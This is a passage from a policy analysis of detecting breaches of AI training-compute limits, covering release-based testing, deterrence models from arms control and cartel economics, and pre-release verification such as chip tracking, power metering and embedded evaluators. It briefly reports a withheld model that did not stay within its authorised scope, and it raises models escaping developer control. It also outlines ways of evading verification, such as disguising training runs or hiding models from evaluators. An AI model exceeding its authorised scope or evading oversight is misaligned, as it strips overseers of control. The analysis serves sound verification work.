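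Epoch AI published its index score six days later. It published its timing measurements for Astra later still, in an appendix to the study of how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models handle long prompts. Timing data are quick to collect. Epoch AI sent 72 requests to GPT-5.6 Terra about four seconds apart, which takes around five minutes. But timing data do little to help a rival estimate Astra's training compute.

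### How quickly each kind of evidence arrives

The publication dates show large differences between kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Model | Released (2026) | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle score, ARC Prize | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 3 September |
| Combined index, Epoch AI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 16 September |
| Time horizon, METR | Claude Opus 4.6 | early February | 20 February |
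| Time horizon, METR | GPT-5.4 | March | 10 April |
| Size from obscure facts, Li | Claude Opus 4.6 | early February | April |
| Size from famous texts, Nikolić | Claude Opus 4.6 | early February | May |
| Size from famous texts, Nikolić | GPT-5.4 | March | May |
| Training compute | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | no reliable figure by early December |

Capability scores usually appear within days or weeks of a model's release, but some take months. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and METR added its time horizon six months later, on 27 June 2025. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models for which it had no time horizon. A rival that relied on METR alone might never get a figure for some models.

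Published capability figures also need correcting, but the corrections have been fairly small. On 3 March, less than two weeks after publishing the time horizon for Opus 4.6, METR fixed a mistake in its statistical model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. It adds that the results are becoming more sensitive to modelling assumptions as AI models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure.

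Size estimates took longer and changed more. Li's corrected figure for Opus 4.6 was less than a third of his first one. The revised paper includes models from June, so a rival would have waited at least four months after the release of Opus 4.6 for the correction.

The test has only 1,400 questions, so running it takes up little of that time. A rival that already had a calibrated test could probably estimate a new model's size within days of its release. Publishing the test's code in advance would help others check the result. Sturb and LawrenceC credit Li's open code for the speed of their corrections in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. Preparation can cut the delay from months to days, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

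A developer can slow this testing with high prices and query limits. Nikolić left out Claude Opus 4 because of its price and Qwen 3.5 Plus because the service limited how fast he could send queries. At 1,000 queries a day, his full test of 123,000 queries would take four months. A rival could spread the queries over many accounts, but the developer might close them.

Waiting longer doesn't usually produce a reliable estimate of training compute. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and outsiders still have no reliable figure for either. Estimates improve mainly when someone discloses or leaks new information. Outsiders may therefore measure a model on the day of its release but never agree on whether its training exceeded a limit stated in FLOP.

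### Models that never come out

If the developer never releases the model, the wait for evidence has no end date, however well outsiders have prepared.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example of a withheld model. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Nothing suggests that OpenAI broke a rule by training it, and there was no agreed training limit. But if there had been one, competitors could not have used tests of released models to check whether GPT-6.1 Astra's training stayed within it.

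Outsiders could test related models. Epoch AI has timed GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI did release, and by November outsiders could also test GPT-6.2 Astra. But they can't tell from either model how much compute went into GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI might have built GPT-6.2 Astra on top of GPT-6.1 Astra or trained it separately, and an outsider would have trouble telling which.

The delays for Mythos and Astra also make detection look faster than it would be in general. Both models reached outside testers, so an average based on such cases leaves out models that developers never shared. Developers withhold models for honest reasons such as safety, cost or disappointing results. A developer in breach could withhold a model to avoid detection and give any of these reasons instead.

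A developer that withholds a model can still use it to write code, run experiments or produce training data for a smaller model. Anthropic could use Mythos internally for 105 days before ordinary customers could buy a comparable model.

A developer could also delay a release until the model no longer looked suspicious. If the parties raised the limit fivefold each year, in line with past growth in training compute, a model trained at nine times the original limit would fall within the new limit after about 16 months. The developer could then claim to have trained it recently. The latest events the model knows about might reveal that its training data were old, but the developer could add a little training on newer text before the release.

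### What happens in eight months

Combining parts of the two timelines gives a rough estimate of the delay after a breach. Suppose a developer trains for 90 days, finishes at nine times the limit and immediately starts using the model internally. It releases the model 105 days later, as Anthropic did with its first generally available model of the Mythos class. The first index score takes another 13 days, as it did for Astra. Rivals then spend 45 days confirming the result with a second method and questioning the developer in private.

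| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From passing the limit to the end of training | 80 |
| Internal use before release | 105 |
| First index score | 13 |
| Confirmation and questions | 45 |
| Total | 243 |

The total delay is eight months. The 45-day figure is an assumption, and for a FLOP limit the evidence might still be too weak after 45 days. Outsiders control only the last 58 days, so the delay would still be about six months even if they could measure the model and reach agreement instantly.

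AI capabilities can change a great deal in that time. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it doubles twice during an eight-month delay. A developer whose model could handle 4-hour tasks when the breach began would have a model capable of 16-hour tasks by the time rivals had their evidence.

The result depends on which estimate of the pace one uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives several:

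| Basis of estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in eight months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older task set, models since 2023 | 165 days | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| Newer task set, models since 2023 | 131 days | 1.9 | 3.6 times |
| Newer task set, models since 2024 | 89 days | 2.7 | 6.6 times |

The newer tasks gave a faster trend because they lowered METR's time horizon estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR published these doubling times before its March correction, which reduced the horizons of recent models more than those of old ones, so the true doubling times are probably a little longer.

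A cheating developer's lead over compliant rivals would also be smaller than two doublings. The trend comes from a period without a training limit and reflects both better methods and larger runs. Compliant developers could keep improving their methods, so they would make some of the same progress during the eight months.

Another way to judge the delay is to compare it with the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. Suppose a developer broke the limit to build a model with new cyber capabilities and released it just over six months later, and rivals were ready to accuse it eight months after the run passed the limit. If that gap held, anyone might by then be able to download an open-weight model that matched the cyber capabilities the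 best closed models had when the breach began.

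## Whether late detection still deters

In the example just given, rivals have evidence of a breach eight months after the training run passed the limit. Detection that late may still deter a developer from cheating, because the developer has to weigh what it would gain in those months against what it would lose afterwards, and consider how likely rivals are to find out.

### What has to follow detection

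Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US government's arms control agency, studied this problem when governments were debating a ban on nuclear tests. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a country only if it fears consequences that outweigh what it gains by cheating. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes the article that made this argument famous, in which Iklé warned that a cheater may expect to talk the other side out of reacting or to withstand the reaction. He argued that negotiators should therefore study how a cheater could escape the penalty as well as how it could escape detection.

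Iklé divided military responses to cheating into restorative and punitive measures. Restorative measures return both sides to where they stood before the agreement. He argued that they deter weakly, because a cheater gains if undetected and is no worse off if caught. Punitive measures, such as a long military build-up, leave the cheater worse off than before. They also cost the injured side money and risk a faster arms race, and he doubted that governments would keep them up.

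Under a training limit, the obvious response to a breach is for rivals to start larger runs of their own. This restorative measure hurts a developer that valued the limit, because it ends everyone else's restraint, but it doesn't deter one that signed only to slow the others down. Completing a matching run also adds to the delay. If rivals needed 90 days for the run and started on the day they had their evidence, they would finish 11 months after the breach.

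Signatories may also be reluctant to respond at all. Roberts describes how American allies came to distrust US evidence of violations, and adds that some must have found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in penalties. Reluctant signatories could easily dispute an estimate of training compute that may be off by a factor of 3.

### Setting a deadline from the cheater's timetable

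The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, has a method for deciding how fast detection must be. Its inspections are meant to deter countries from diverting nuclear material "by the risk of early detection", in the words of an IAEA article. The deadline depends on the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb if it had already built and tested everything else. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these figures:

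| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals are less strict than they look. For metal, the goal for detection time is longer than the conversion time, so a country could finish the parts before inspectors were due to notice the loss. Inspectors also don't expect to catch everything. When they plan their sampling of nuclear accounts, they aim for a 90% chance of detection at the high setting and only 20% at the low one. The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary keeps the conversion times and describes detection time as the time inspectors have to detect a step before the cheater completes its path.

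For a training limit, the equivalent of conversion time runs from when a developer passes the limit until it has an advantage that rivals can't reverse. In the eight-month example, the developer finishes its model 80 days after passing the limit and starts using it immediately. If signatories fear what the developer can do with the finished model, they have 80 days, and evidence that takes 243 days comes far too late. If they mainly fear losing customers to a better product, they have longer, because sales begin only after 185 days and take time to grow. Signatories therefore have to agree on what they fear before they can judge whether detection is timely.

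### Secret price cuts

Economists have studied a similar problem among companies that fix prices. Each member of a cartel profits from the high price, but can profit even more by secretly undercutting the others. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) argues that enforcing such an agreement is basically a matter of detecting cheating, because the other members will match a price cut once they know about it. If they detect cuts only slowly and incompletely, the cartel has to keep prices close to the competitive level, so that cheating gains little, or restrict the agreement to areas it can police. For AI, the first option corresponds to a training limit so high that few developers would want to exceed it, and the second to limiting only what outsiders can test, such as the capability of products on sale.

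In Stigler's theory, a secret discount benefits a cheating firm only if it attracts customers, and rivals can infer the cheating from those customers' moves. He calculates how much business a firm can win from a rival before the rival infers cheating. With two sellers whose customers return 95% of the time, the figure is 6.9% of average sales if there are 20 buyers and 1.5% if there are 400. A developer has far more room to cheat, because even with an error factor of 3, rivals reliably catch only breaches of nine times the limit or more. A developer can also benefit from a model without selling it, and that gain leaves no trace in the market.

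But small chances of detection can add up. Stigler calculates that a rival with a 1% chance of hearing about any one secret discount has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one of 100. The general formula is 1 − (1 − x)^n, for n discounts and a chance x of hearing about each. Likewise, if 100 employees know about a forbidden training run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 63%. This assumes that they decide independently, which they might not do if the developer chose them for their loyalty.

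Economists later showed that a cartel can sustain its agreement even when its members can see the market price but not one another's sales. A low price may mean that someone has cheated or that demand has fallen. The members can deter cheating by starting a price war whenever the price drops below a set level, and ending it after a set time. In the resulting equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The members still have to carry out the price wars, because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

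A training limit enforced through benchmark scores would work similarly. A compliant developer would sometimes make a discovery that raised its scores enough to look like a breach, and its rivals would have to respond even if they suspected it had complied. If their response ended after a set time, the agreement could at least survive these mistakes.

### A model of the decision to cheat

Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, set out the usual starting point for analysing such agreements. Firms compete repeatedly, and in any one period a firm earns most by cheating while the others comply, less if everyone complies, and least if cooperation has broken down.

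Under a training limit, let c be a developer's monthly profit from complying, d its profit from cheating, and p its profit once rivals punish it. With probability q, rivals detect a breach after L months and punish the developer from then on. Otherwise, they never detect it. The discount factor, δ, is how much the developer values a dollar next month compared with a dollar today.

A cheater earns d for the first L months. After that it earns p with probability q and continues to earn d with probability 1 − q. If each month counts δ times as much as the one before, its average monthly profit is

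d − qδ^L × (d − p)

Cheating doesn't pay if this average is no higher than c, which is the same as

(d − c) × (1 − qδ^L) ≤ q × (c − p) × δ^L

The cheater expects to spend a share qδ^L of its discounted future under punishment. The left side is its gain during the rest of that future, and the right side is its loss while rivals punish it.

Suppose a developer earns 10 a month by complying, 11 by cheating and 8 under punishment, so that d − c is 1 and c − p is 2. Its monthly discount factor is 0.97, so a dollar a year from now is worth 69 cents today. The condition becomes qδ^L ≥ 1/3. If detection were immediate, a detection probability of 0.33 would be enough to deter cheating. The required probability rises to about 0.40 with a 6-month delay, 0.43 with 8 months and 0.58 with 18 months. Beyond about 36 months, even certain detection would not deter.

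In this model, halving the probability of detection weakens deterrence as much as adding 23 months to the delay. For breaches at twice the limit, a rival with an error factor of 3 raises an alarm only 27% of the time. That is below the one-third chance needed to deter even without a delay, so the developer would not be deterred however fast the rival worked. For breaches at five times the limit, the rate is 78%, and detection could come more than two years later and still deter.

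Those alarm rates apply only to models that developers release. If a cheater released its model only half the time, a 78% chance of detection would fall to 39%, which is too low to deter cheating at eight months.

False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they make compliance less rewarding. If rivals also punish a compliant developer with probability f after the same delay, the condition becomes

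d − c ≤ δ^L × (q × (d − p) − f × (c − p))

A false-alarm rate of 5% raises the required probability at eight months from 0.43 to 0.46, and a rate of 20% raises it to 0.56.

The result is more sensitive to the size of the penalty. If punishment costs the developer only 0.5 a month instead of 2, the required probability of detection at eight months is 0.85. In the case Iklé called "tails we're even", rivals merely return the developer to the profit it earned by complying, so c − p is zero and no probability of detection is high enough to deter it.

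### When the lead lasts

So far, the model assumes that rivals can punish a developer as severely after 18 months as after six. This is reasonable for price cuts, since a cartel can start a price war at any time. The assumption fails if a secretly trained AI model speeds up its developer's research. The developer could use it to find better training methods or write better software, and would keep these even if rivals forced it to delete the AI model. The developer's profit under punishment, p, would then rise with the delay in detection.

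Suppose the penalty, c − p, starts at 2 and shrinks by a fixed amount for each month that the breach goes undetected. The table gives the probability of detection needed to deter:

| Delay | Penalty stays at 2 | Shrinks by 0.1 a month | Shrinks by 0.2 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 6 months | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 8 months | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 12 months | 0.48 | 0.80 | impossible |
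| 18 months | 0.58 | impossible | impossible |

In the last column, even certain detection deters nothing if it comes after nine months. When the penalty shrinks this fast, an eight-month delay nearly eliminates deterrence, whereas it would otherwise weaken it only modestly. If detection comes after one month, whether the lead lasts makes little difference.

A developer may also expect the contest to end soon. If it sees a 7% chance each month that one company will gain a decisive lead, after which nothing else matters, its effective monthly discount factor falls to about 0.90. Even with a fixed penalty, the probability of detection needed to deter it is then 0.76 if detection takes eight months, and certain detection would not deter it if detection takes more than about 11 months.

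How quickly the penalty would shrink depends on how much AI models speed up AI research. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though these figures come from ratings by its own models. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Neither claim measures how much faster research goes as a result.

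Released models don't show a sustained doubling in the pace of improvement. GPT-6 Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 16 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is close to the usual rate. At twice that rate, the gain would have been about 30 points. But this is weak evidence about the coming year, because most of the change Anthropic describes happened in 2026 and may not yet have affected released models.

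Over an eight-month delay, a secret model that made its developer's research 25% faster would gain the developer two months on its rivals, and one that doubled the speed would gain it eight, in addition to the lead from the model itself. Rivals often catch up quickly, as open-weight models have done in cyber capabilities, but they do so partly by studying and distilling released models, which they could not do with a secret one.

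### The case for checking after release

Rivals can test a released model without inspectors, special hardware or anyone's consent, and they can start before any treaty or other agreement exists. Testing also costs far less than training. Even ARC Prize's best run of GPT-6 Astra under its standard set-up cost about $26,000, while a training run of 9e26 FLOP would cost well over $1 billion at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation.

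That cost is also a reason to expect a release. Few developers can afford to spend so much on a model that earns nothing, and selling it exposes it to tests. Stigler reasoned the same way about price cuts, and this is probably the best argument for relying on released models. A developer could sell only a smaller model distilled from the secret one, but an unusually strong small model would also attract attention.

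Rivals can also respond by exceeding the limit themselves, since they already have the chips and staff for large runs and don't need a court to agree with them first. If signatories value the limit and leads fade quickly, the threat of losing the agreement may be enough to deter violations. In the model with a fixed penalty, a developer that faces a 50% chance of detection after eight months does better by complying.

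Stigler was writing about cartels, however, and people who work on verifying AI agreements mostly start with the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that has not yet been formally peer reviewed, describes six layers of verification, none of which is testing products on sale. It lists open-source information only among the less robust supplements, alongside satellite images.

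### The case against

A developer can recoup its spending on a forbidden model without releasing it. It can use the model to improve its next compliant product, and rivals will see only that product. Lifland's call for audited reports rests on a similar worry. Checking after release works worst against a developer that keeps its forbidden model in-house and gains a lasting lead from it.

Deterrence also fails if the developer doesn't expect the harm. Suppose the parties adopted the limit because a very capable model might escape its developer's control or be stolen. Either could happen during internal use, months before release. A developer that thought its precautions were good enough would ignore that risk when deciding whether to cheat, and a penalty afterwards would not undo the damage.

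By the time rivals have their evidence, the model may also have many customers. Governments and companies that depend on it would have a reason to oppose any penalty that took it away. Roberts makes the related point that when a treaty has many members, those not endangered by a violation may not be willing to help enforce the rules.

The case for checking after release is therefore fairly good if the limit is on what products can do, the penalty is large and leads fade. It is poor if the danger comes from internal use. It is also poor for a limit on FLOP, because outsiders may never have a reliable estimate of the FLOP used.

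### Evidence before release

To avoid waiting for a release, the parties would need evidence from inside the data centres or from people who work there. Baker and colleagues divide the task in two. Verifiers have to confirm that the uses of chips that a developer declares are what it says they are, and that it has no large undeclared uses. The main sources of evidence differ in what they can establish:

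| Evidence | Earliest it could arrive | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Before training | How many chips a developer has, and where | What the chips are doing |
| Power metering | First day of a run | Whether a site is training a model | Which model, and whether it is within the limit |
| Compute accounting | During a run | Chip-hours used by each run | Work on chips that nobody has declared |
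| Embedded evaluators | During training or internal use | Capability of unreleased models | Models that the developer hides from them |
| Whistleblowers | At any time | Hidden runs and false records | Whether anyone will come forward |

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to find, and a developer can spread one training run over many smaller sites, but all AI chips pass through a narrow supply chain. Inspectors could immediately start counting the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. They might confirm the location of future chips by timing how quickly they respond to servers around the world, though those chips would need better protection against tampering.

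The parties could also make forbidden training harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into small groups (for example, of 128), with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still generate text for customers, but it couldn't exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run.

Compute accounting, which relies on a registry of everything the chips do, could shorten the delay the most. If auditors checked the registry every month, they would discover an over-limit run within a month of when it passed the limit, instead of after eight months. For the penalty that shrinks fastest in the table above, the shorter delay lowers the detection probability needed to deter from 0.91 to 0.37.

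Where auditors can't see the registry or don't trust it, a power meter could show whether a site is training at all. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), an October preprint, explains that a training run repeats a cycle about once a second, in which the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. This gives the site's electricity use a regular rhythm, while serving customers makes it fluctuate irregularly. The rhythm speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links clog, so the paper tracks it with an algorithm that finds the most likely path of a drifting signal through noise.

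With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each test used five minutes of data, so a site that never trained anything would set off about three false alarms a day, and verifiers would need to combine results from many tests before acting. With a day of observation and a much lower false-alarm rate, the method still detected at least 87% of disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute.

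All these results come from simulated data, and Kimpson and colleagues have not tested the method at a real data centre. They warn that other loads with a similar rhythm would trigger the alarm. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from measurements such as power use if a government was trying to deceive the verifier. The simulations are a reason for more optimism, but they aren't conclusive.

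The meter can show that a developer is training, but not how much compute the run has used. Its value therefore depends on a rule requiring developers to declare runs in advance, which would make any undeclared run a violation, whatever its size. In the eight-month example, the run passes the limit on day 10, but a meter could detect the training on day 1, and the parties could ask about it before the run broke the limit.

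Evaluators who work inside a company could test models long before customers can. In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and Anthropic unilaterally committed to doing so. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators with access to Mythos from its first day of internal use could have started testing it 105 days before the public release of a comparable model. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company that wanted to cheat could keep its evaluators away from the relevant project.

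Many of these methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the chip features and external sensors until much more research has been done. Whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff need less preparation, but it is unclear how well they work.

The parties could combine several imperfect methods. If inspectors had a 50% chance of discovering a breach before release and rivals had an independent 40% chance of detecting it afterwards, the combined chance would be 70%. If penalties shrank by 0.2 a month and evidence took six months to emerge, neither method would be enough to deter a breach on its own, but the two together would be, by a small margin.

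### Letting a release trigger an inspection

A suspicious release can be investigated before anyone is accused. In nuclear inspections, an anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from a country diverting material, or that stops inspectors from concluding that it hasn't. The IAEA's examples include a broken seal and a large discrepancy in the accounts. Inspectors have to resolve an anomaly, but it doesn't prove that the country has cheated.

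The parties to a training limit could define anomalies for released models in the same way. One might be a compute estimate above the limit, and another a jump in capability accompanied by a jump in factual recall. The procedure could then run as follows:

1. A signatory reports the anomaly to a neutral inspectorate, along with its data.
2. The inspectorate repeats the tests and asks the developer for an explanation.
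3. If the explanation is inadequate, inspectors examine the training records and re-run a sample of the work.
4. They tell the other signatories only whether the developer kept to the limit.

Because an inspection does less harm than a false accusation, the parties could accept more false alarms and set a lower alarm level. If they set it at the limit itself instead of at the limit multiplied by the error factor, the smallest breach they would catch 95% of the time would fall from nine times the limit to three times with an error factor of 3, and from 100 times to ten times with a factor of 10. But a compliant developer that trained exactly at the limit would face an inspection after half its releases, and one that trained at half the limit would face an inspection after about 15% of them if the error factor were 3.

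The procedure works only if the records exist, so the agreement would have to require them long before anyone was under suspicion. A developer would have to keep its registry from the start of every large run, in a form it couldn't alter later. The records should also cover any models that generated training data for the released one, so that inspectors could discover a secret teacher model that rivals have no way to test.

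The accused developer might refuse to let inspectors in. The IAEA counts denial of access as itself a possible anomaly, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation of its procedures. Signatories could then respond to the refusal without settling the dispute over FLOP.

A neutral inspectorate might also reduce the antitrust problem. Overgaard and Møllgaard note that competition authorities disapprove of rivals exchanging detailed information, because it helps them coordinate. If developers sent their training records to the inspectorate rather than to one another, they would learn much less about each other's plans. They would also have less reason to report anomalies just to see a competitor's secrets.

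A model that its developer never releases can't trigger an inspection in this way. To deter a developer from keeping a forbidden model in-house, inspectors would also have to visit some sites at random.
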